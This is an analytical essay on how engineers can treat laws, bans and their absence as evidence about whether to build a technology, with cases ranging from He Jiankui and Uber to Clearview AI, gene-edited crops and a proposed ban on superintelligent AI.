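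He Jiankui did eventually go public, posting videos under his own name and defending the work at a conference in Hong Kong. The encyclopedia describes several philosophers who think covert lawbreaking can count as civil disobedience if the person later takes responsibility, as Edward Snowden did after leaking secret documents about American surveillance. If taking responsibility were enough to justify the lawbreaking, it would help He Jiankui's case too. But he revealed the experiment too late for anyone to prevent it, and he had deceived the people whose job was to check it.

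Zimmermann risked going to prison himself, but He Jiankui's experiment put the children at risk, and they would have had to live with the results. They could not consent, the edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV, and nobody knew what else the procedure might have changed in their DNA. Clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm, so the experiment also fails the conditions of last resort and of doing no more than necessary.

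Chinese lawmakers responded by making the law stricter. Since March 2021, implanting edited human embryos has been a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. The old rules were good evidence against editing embryos for pregnancy, which most geneticists at the time thought was unsafe. Several companies have since announced plans to edit embryos, and some are looking for places where the law allows it.

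### Companies that break rules in order to change them

Some companies plan from the start to change a law that blocks their business. The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call this regulatory entrepreneurship. Such a company may start trading in a legal grey area, or clearly break the rules, and try to become "too big to ban" before regulators can act. It then asks its customers to lobby for it.

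Uber is the usual example of a company that defied regulators before the law changed to allow its business. Regulators ordered it to stop in 2010, a few months after it began carrying passengers in San Francisco as UberCab. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013 California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies, with rules on insurance and criminal record checks, and most other states later passed laws allowing such companies.

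Defenders of the practice have a strong case. Many cities limited the number of taxis, which helped the owners of taxi licences more than passengers. In New York a licence sold for over a million dollars. A competitor who asked for a change in the law would have faced an organised industry with a great deal to lose, while people who could not find a taxi had no lobby. Breaking the rules also produced evidence that a debate could not have. As Dickinson argues, lawmakers have trouble learning what people would do with a product that nobody may sell. Once Uber was running, it was clear that people wanted it. Steven Levitt and four other economists, some of whom worked for Uber, estimated in 2016 that its cheapest service gave American riders about $6.8 billion of value in one year beyond what they paid.

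Uber's profit motive does not settle the matter either. The encyclopedia points out that many civil disobedients had much to gain from their protests, and that sincerity does not require selflessness. But Uber was less open than they were. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that it had used software called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers and to show them fake cars. Someone who wants to convince the public that a rule is wrong has no reason to hide from the people enforcing it. Others also bore the risk. Drivers could have their cars impounded, passengers often rode with unclear insurance, and many taxi drivers had borrowed heavily to buy licences that then lost most of their value.

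When a company grows too big to ban, the eventual change in the law is also hard to interpret. By the time legislators voted, Uber had millions of customers and employed lobbyists, much as dairy farmers had organised supporters when Canada banned margarine. If pressure from an interested group makes a ban poor evidence about a product, the same is true of a repeal. Better evidence that the taxi rules were mistaken is that passengers kept choosing Uber and few suffered the harms the rules were meant to prevent.

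This defence should not cover products whose harm falls on people who are not customers. A ride-hailing company that proves dangerous can later lose its permit, and most of the people in its cars chose to ride. A company that released gene-drive mosquitoes and then asked its users to write to their representatives would already have made the decision for everyone, because the release might be impossible to reverse.

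### Professional guidance for engineers

The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, requires members to follow the laws and employer policies that apply to their work unless there is "a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". Under the code, a rule may be unethical if its moral basis is inadequate or it causes recognisable harm. Members should challenge such rules, and should consider using existing channels before breaking them. Anyone who breaks a rule must consider the consequences and accept responsibility.

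This is quite close to Rawls's account, but with a weaker last-resort condition. The test of recognisable harm is too easy to pass, because almost every rule harms somebody. The ban on jammers, for example, leaves theatres with ringing phones. Engineers should apply the test together with the demand for a compelling justification, which the theatre owner does not have.

Albert and Grimmelmann quote the code's words about inadequate moral basis and recognisable harm to support the researchers who defied the hacking law. They leave out its advice to consider existing channels and its requirement to accept responsibility. The researchers who timed their announcements to avoid trouble would have struggled to meet that requirement. Albert and Grimmelmann's main argument is still good. They say that computer scientists relied on their profession's norms and their own judgment, and that equating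 legality with ethics is "a lazy shorthand". They also accept that the law is an important part of deciding what to do.

The professional norms were better evidence than one person's opinion would have been. According to Albert and Grimmelmann, the vast majority of computer scientists considered scanning and scraping acceptable. In the example of the ten teams, a team was almost certainly right to disagree with a ban if nearly everyone else competent to judge also disagreed with it. Computer scientists are not entirely independent, since many use scraped data in their own work, but judges and prosecutors with no such interest later came to a similar view.

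They also write that the areas of greatest legal risk are often those where computing professionals' work "is most necessary", which is harder to accept. That may be true of security research, because companies with something to hide have used the law against the people who might find it. But as a general rule, it would count illegality in a technology's favor. Work on nerve agents carries the greatest legal risks in chemistry, and He Jiankui's work carried great legal risk too.

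Judging from these cases, an engineer who is thinking of breaking a ban should be able to say what worried the lawmakers and why it does not apply. She should ask whether a lawsuit, a licence or a small public demonstration would do instead, and whether people in her field with nothing to gain agree with her. She should also be willing to let regulators watch. If the main danger falls on her, and other people could reverse the result, she has much more room to act on her own judgment.

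### Laws that nobody can break

Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, worries that technology will make disobedience impossible. Cameras and data analysis can detect almost every offence, and some devices prevent offences outright. For example, drone makers can program their aircraft not to fly near airports. Custers thinks lawmakers learn that a rule is unfair partly because people break it, so they may not find out if nobody can.

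He compares legal systems to evolving species. Mutations give a species the variety it needs to adapt, though most bring no benefit. Breaches of the law, and officials' decisions to overlook them, give a legal system similar variety, and legislators and courts can choose which departures to make permanent. His example is blasphemy, which many Western countries stopped prosecuting in the 1970s and 1980s before repealing the laws against it. Morgentaler's acquittals worked in a similar way. After three juries refused to convict him, Quebec's justice minister told the federal government in 1976 that the province could no longer enforce the abortion law.

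The comparison is imperfect, as Custers partly recognises. In biology, the fittest variant is the one that survives, but an unjust rule can survive for centuries if it suits powerful people. Protesters also choose which laws to break, whereas mutations are random, so their choices are evidence of which rules are causing trouble.

Custers considers a "right to break the law" a contradiction in terms. He wants officials and judges to keep the discretion to overlook a breach if they explain why. For instance, a judge can take into account that a speeding driver's wife was in labour, which a speed camera does not detect. Custers also says that societies should decide which rules need unconditional compliance. The ban on chemical weapons is an obvious candidate, because a single breach could kill thousands of people and lawmakers would learn nothing new from it.

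For most other bans, imperfect enforcement makes the law more useful as evidence. The jammer ban has lasted for decades, during which people could break it and some did. The results, as with the accountant and the fire department, confirmed that the FCC was right to worry. If no phone jammer could have been switched on, engineers would have had to take the FCC's word for it.

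## Technologies the law has not caught up with

The FCC has had decades to learn what phone jammers do, but engineers with a new device often find no law about it, or only a rule that lawmakers wrote for something else. This happens because technology tends to change faster than the law, a tendency called the pacing problem.

The law lags behind technology partly because rulemaking is slow. Dickinson explains that American agencies must go through more and more steps to make or change a rule, and may face a lawsuit when they finish. Many therefore issue informal guidance instead. A detailed rule about one device can stay in force long after engineers have replaced the device.

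### Collingridge's dilemma

Faster lawmaking would solve only part of the problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology only while it is new, when nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads.

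By the time researchers showed in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, most British men smoked. Cigarettes are still legal in almost every country, though they kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them. Their legality shows how hard it is to ban something that millions of people already use, and is not a good reason to think they should have been invented.

The dilemma tends to hold, but it has exceptions. CFCs had been in use for more than forty years when chemists discovered the danger, but manufacturers found substitutes at modest cost.

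Lawmakers who ban a technology early have little information to go on, so a later ban is usually better evidence, as with asbestos. The absence of a ban is weak evidence at either stage, because lawmakers may not have looked at the technology early on and may be afraid to restrict it later.

### What the absence of a ban shows

Suppose that engineers again start with a 30% chance that their device should not be built, and then learn that no law forbids it. Suppose also that lawmakers have so far banned 5% of harmful new technologies and 1% of acceptable ones, so 95% of the harmful ones and 99% of the acceptable ones have no ban. The likelihood ratio of finding no ban is 95 to 99, or about 0.96. This lowers the odds from 3:7 to about 2.9:7, and the probability from 30% to about 29%.

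A ban from the same lawmakers would have a ratio of five and would raise the 30% to 68%.

The absence of a ban becomes more informative as lawmakers catch up:

| Harmful technologies banned so far | Acceptable technologies banned so far | Chance the device is bad if there is a ban | Chance the device is bad if there is no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 68% | 29% |
| 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |

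For engineers, the lack of a law against their product is stronger evidence that it is acceptable if lawmakers have had time to consider it. Lawmakers have known about kitchen knives for centuries and still allow them, which is good evidence that selling them is acceptable. If a device is six months old, the lack of a law mostly reflects how new it is. A legislature that held hearings on a ban and voted it down has made a judgment, and engineers should give that judgment as much weight as a vote to pass the ban.

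Even after careful consideration, lawmakers may leave something legal without approving of it. Bowles gives the example of watching a young child drown in a paddling pool, which is legal in the United Kingdom for anyone who has no duty of care towards the child. He also mentions Martin Shkreli, a drug company executive who in 2015 legally raised the price of a drug for HIV patients from $13.50 a pill to $750. Liberal states leave many wrongs unpunished because policing them would be intrusive or would do more harm than good. A product may therefore never be banned if cruelty is the only objection to it.

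### Face search and Clearview AI

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, told a conference that the company had built facial recognition software and "withheld it". Simpson (2011), a campaigner at the group Consumer Watchdog, reported the remark in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* Schmidt told a university audience that the system could name the people in a picture of a room. According to the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, he said it had an even chance of recognising someone who faced the camera if the internet held at least 13 pictures of them.

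American federal law did not forbid face search in 2011, but that was almost no evidence about whether an engineer should build it. Google's decision to hold the technology back was better evidence. The company knew what the software could do and stood to profit from it, so its reasons were probably serious. Not all of them concerned other people's privacy. According to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, Google's Eric Schmidt also worried that popularizing the technology would lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences. A company might fear such laws even if its product were harmless.

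Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, built the kind of face-search tool that Google had held back. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal's official summary of a British ruling, describes how the product works. Programs copy pictures of faces from public websites, and algorithms turn each face into a set of numbers, which is stored in a searchable database. A police force uploads a photograph and receives the most similar faces, with related data. The database holds tens of billions of images.

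Canada had no law on face search either, but it had general privacy laws. In February 2021 four Canadian privacy commissioners reported that Clearview had broken them. They objected that the company was putting everyone, including people not suspected of anything, into a permanent police line-up. Clearview, which had stopped operating in Canada in July 2020, argued that Alberta's privacy law did not apply to an American company with no Canadian business. *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court rejected this argument on 4 December 2026. The judges reasoned that Clearview had sold its service in the province before July 2020, and that it had set up its business so that it could not avoid collecting Albertans' faces. Courts in Quebec and British Columbia had ruled against the company earlier that year.

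In Britain, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to stop. A tribunal decided the next year that he had no power to do so, but the Upper Tribunal decided in October 2025 that he did (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The law covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in Britain, and the judges interpreted "monitoring" to include automatically collecting and sorting data for others to use later, even if no person is watching. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days in October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). News outlets had not reported a judgment by early December.

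Not every one of these rulings is a judgment against face search. The British judges have decided only whether the law applies to Clearview, and another tribunal must still decide whether the company broke it. In July 2026, a US federal appeals court threw out a settlement of privacy claims against Clearview, but Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* explains that the problem was how the lawyers had represented the claimants. The Canadian commissioners' finding is much more useful because they concluded that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting the images, which comes close to concluding that nobody should have built the database.

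The European Union explicitly banned face scraping in its AI Act. Legislators wrote this ban after years of investigations into a real product, so it is better evidence than a ban on an imagined one. But it came eight years after Clearview began. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview's lawyers have argued that an order to delete its data could end the business. In 2017 such an order would have done the company little harm, which is Collingridge's point. In the Czech article *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), Vlačihová calls Clearview a test of Europe's ability to enforce its privacy law and writes that the test is going badly so far.

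Clearview is also evidence for Dickinson's view that general laws already cover most new technologies. In 2017, few laws dealt specifically with face search outside Illinois, which since 2008 had required companies to get people's consent for face scans. But plenty of general law was relevant to putting strangers' faces in a police database without their consent. That law worked slowly, though. The Canadian investigation began in 2020 and the courts were still hearing appeals in 2026, while the database kept growing.

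None of this settles whether the benefits of face search outweigh the harm, which depends partly on who uses it. American police have used Clearview to identify men who sexually abused children, and US immigration officers now pay for it too, as Cushing and Masnick note on the website Techdirt.

### Gene-edited crops under an old law

Sometimes a law applies to a new technology only because of how lawyers classify it. Under the EU's 2001 rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), anyone who wants to grow or sell one must first get it through a safety assessment, and must label and trace it afterwards. The legislators exempted plants made by mutagenesis, which means causing mutations in a plant's own DNA. At the time, breeders did this by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the few useful plants that resulted. They used radiation to produce the Rio Red grapefruit.

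About a decade later, scientists developed tools such as CRISPR, which can change a chosen spot in a plant's DNA. Changing DNA this way is also mutagenesis, so French farming groups that opposed it asked the courts whether the exemption covered it. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not. The judges reasoned that the legislators had meant to exempt only methods with a long safety record, and that the risks of the new methods might turn out to be similar to those of inserting foreign genes.

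Suppose one breeder uses radiation to produce a wheat plant with a useful mutation, and another produces the same mutation with CRISPR. The first can sell the seeds under the ordinary rules, but the second has to go through the GMO process. The radiation has probably caused many other mutations that nobody has looked for. If the law treats the riskier plant more leniently, its stricter treatment of the CRISPR plant is poor evidence that the CRISPR plant is dangerous.

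The judges had a reason for caution, since the new methods had no long record in 2018. But they were deciding what legislators had meant in 2001, not whether a particular wheat was safe to eat. A court's decision about how to classify a technology is good evidence about it only if the technology has the feature that worried the original lawmakers.

The EU has since changed its rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that sorts the plants into two categories, according to its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants in the first category are equivalent to ones that could occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, and the GMO rules will no longer apply to them once officials have verified this. Plants in the second stay under the GMO rules, though with a relaxed risk assessment for some of them. The law firm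 Osborne Clarke describes the change as a move from regulating plants by how breeders made them to regulating them by their final genetic make-up. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to the EU's GMO rules in three decades.

The European Commission says the new rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, a company with a gene-edited wheat must still follow the GMO rules, although legislators have already decided that many such plants are no different from conventional ones. The four-step argument has little force during these two years because the GMO rules are still binding but are no longer a warning. By contrast, a law that a court strikes down for a technical reason can still be a warning after it stops being binding.

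A statement criticizing the reform, which EUbusiness published as *New GMOs* (2026), accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Shoppers who want to avoid gene-edited food have reason to want labels, and small breeders have reason to want limits on patents. These concerns justify debate about the terms on which companies may sell the plants, but they are not evidence that the plants are dangerous.

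Classification can also leave out things that lawmakers would have banned. In the 2000s, British shops sold "legal highs", drugs that resembled banned ones but differed enough in chemical structure to fall outside the official list. When the government banned mephedrone in 2010, sellers moved to other compounds. In 2016, instead of listing each new compound, Parliament banned the supply of almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. When a product is designed to avoid a ban, its legality is no evidence in its favour, and the engineer should ask whether the reason for the ban still applies to it.

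### When a project is legal in only a few places

Since 2025, several companies have said they want to edit the genes of human embryos to prevent inherited disease. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that one of them, Preventive in San Francisco, had looked for countries where this might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would do the safety research first and would not go ahead if the method proved unsafe. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering an application for a trial.

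He Jiankui broke the rules of his own country. A company that moves to a more permissive country may break none, but few countries would accept it. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of these with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

The 75 bans represent fewer than 75 separate judgments, because many European countries joined a 1997 convention that forbids changes to the genes of a person's descendants, and others may have copied their neighbours. Some bans reflect religious beliefs about embryos, or the memory of Nazi eugenics in Germany, and a builder may not share all of those concerns. But the worry that editing might damage a child's DNA does not depend on religion or history. Embryos are also the same everywhere, so differences in local conditions,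 which can make a ban on raw milk right in one country and wrong in another, do not explain why a few places allow embryo editing.

A country may allow something because it examined the question and approved, or because it never examined it. Mitochondrial donation is an example of both. Some women carry faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and can pass on severe disease. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' genetic material into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. Britain held public consultations and scientific reviews, and in 2015 Parliament voted to let licensed clinics offer the treatment. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced that a boy had been born after his team carried out a similar procedure in Mexico. Zhang explained that in Mexico "there are no rules". Unlike Mexico's lack of rules, the British vote is useful evidence for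 a doctor in a third country who is deciding whether to offer the treatment.

The fact that one country allows a procedure would not mean much even if every government had thought about it, because the unilateralist's curse applies to governments too. If each of 50 governments independently has a 2% chance of wrongly allowing a harmful procedure, the chance that at least one allows it is about 64%. A company that searches the world for a permissive law will therefore probably find one even if its project is a bad idea. If 49 governments refuse a procedure and one allows it, the refusals are much better evidence about whether it should go ahead.

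The companies could reply that a ban based on safety should end once the method is safe, and that somebody must do the research to find out. They are right that safety may stop being a reason for the ban. But research on embryos that nobody implants is legal in several countries, and it can answer many of the safety questions. Most at-risk couples can also have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so few families need gene editing to avoid a disease.

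The same reasoning applies to software that claims to read emotions. In 2024 Sharma found that no major US federal policy dealt with such software, while the EU had banned it at work and in schools. Sharma reports that one senator had called the technology "bunk science" and that a federal standards agency had described some of it as experimental. The link between faces and feelings is no more reliable in the United States than in Europe, so an American engineer can take the European ban as a warning, and the lack of a similar US law does not weaken it.

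### What a proposed ban shows

Lawmakers sometimes propose a ban before they know much about a technology, or before it exists. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not passed, would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI.

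The introduction of a bill is very weak evidence, because a single legislator can introduce one. Congress has 535 voting members. If each had a 1% chance of proposing a ban on some well-known and harmless technology, there would be about a 99.5% chance that at least one would. Dickinson cites a list of more than 150 federal bills about AI from one two-year Congress. The failure of a bill is also weak evidence, since most bills fail whatever their merits. A bill becomes more informative as it passes through hearings and votes that a bad proposal might not survive.

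A proposed law is still useful for the arguments people make about it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and that the first serious failure might be impossible to undo. In October 2025, many people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a public statement calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that such systems can be safe and strong public support for building them. Critics object to the Sanders bill's scope. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Other opponents say that such bans would give up large benefits, and that countries without a ban would carry on building the technology.

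The disagreement about scope follows from Collingridge's dilemma. If legislators wait until a dangerous system exists, it may be too late to act, so they have to ban traits that might lead to one. Nobody can yet be sure which traits those are, so a ban is likely to cover some harmless systems. An engineer whose system has a trait the bill would ban should ask whether the supporters' reason applies to it. If the system could become much harder to control, the engineer should take the warning seriously even though the bill isn't law. If it is an ordinary chatbot that the bill covers by accident, the bill is hardly evidence against it.

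### Deciding without a law

In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguishes hard ethics, the moral reasoning people use to make, change or challenge laws, from soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond complying with the law. Campaigners were doing hard ethics when they pressed the EU to ban emotion recognition at work, and Google was doing soft ethics when it held back its face search to protect privacy. Floridi thinks soft ethics is appropriate only where the existing law is broadly decent, because an engineer who obeys a wicked law and also does good deeds is still doing what the wicked law requires.

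Under his division, an engineer still has to decide whether a legal technology is right to build. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of companies that train AI models on artists' pictures without asking. American copyright law might allow this, but ignoring the artists' wishes could still be wrong.

Deciding not to build something is a harder choice, and computer scientists have had few methods for making it. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) organised a conference discussion, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, about how practitioners should decide and who should have the final say. They asked which values should guide the decision, how to take account of everyone it affects, and how an engineer could defend a refusal to her superiors. They also pointed out that an engineer who objects to a project usually has no power to stop it. Their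 abstract does not offer a method for answering these questions.

One answer is to reverse the burden of proof for kinds of systems that often go wrong. Sharma cites work by Angelina Wang and colleagues, who studied software that predicts what individuals will do so that institutions can make decisions about them. They concluded that such software should count as "presumptively illegitimate" until its developers show that it avoids a list of common faults. Where there is no ban, a presumption like this can partly substitute for one. Engineers can learn from it what has usually gone wrong, and they can overcome it with good evidence.

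The main objection is that private ethical judgment is unaccountable. Legislators must publish their laws and face elections, and people can challenge a statute in court. Nobody elected Google to decide whether the public should have face search, and nobody could appeal. A company can also choose whichever principles suit a decision it has already made. Pistilli and colleagues, using Floridi's term, call this "ethics shopping". Private restraint may not last, either. Less than two months after Schmidt's remarks, Simpson complained that Google had bought a facial recognition company, Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition. The Information reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, dropped the idea of putting facial recognition in its smart glasses and later revived it.

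The objection is strongest when a company relies on its private judgment to build something. Clearview decided for billions of people that their photographs belonged in a police database. A company that decides not to build something usually imposes much less on others, because its customers can go elsewhere and a legislature can still pay someone to build it. Refusing is harder to justify when there is no alternative, such as when only one company can make a vaccine.

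One company's restraint also cannot stop others from building a technology, as Clearview showed, so accountability and effectiveness are both reasons to make the decision more public. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 published their reasons and invited others to a conference to debate them. Google disclosed its decision to hold back face search in a remark at a conference, and could have reversed it without telling anyone.
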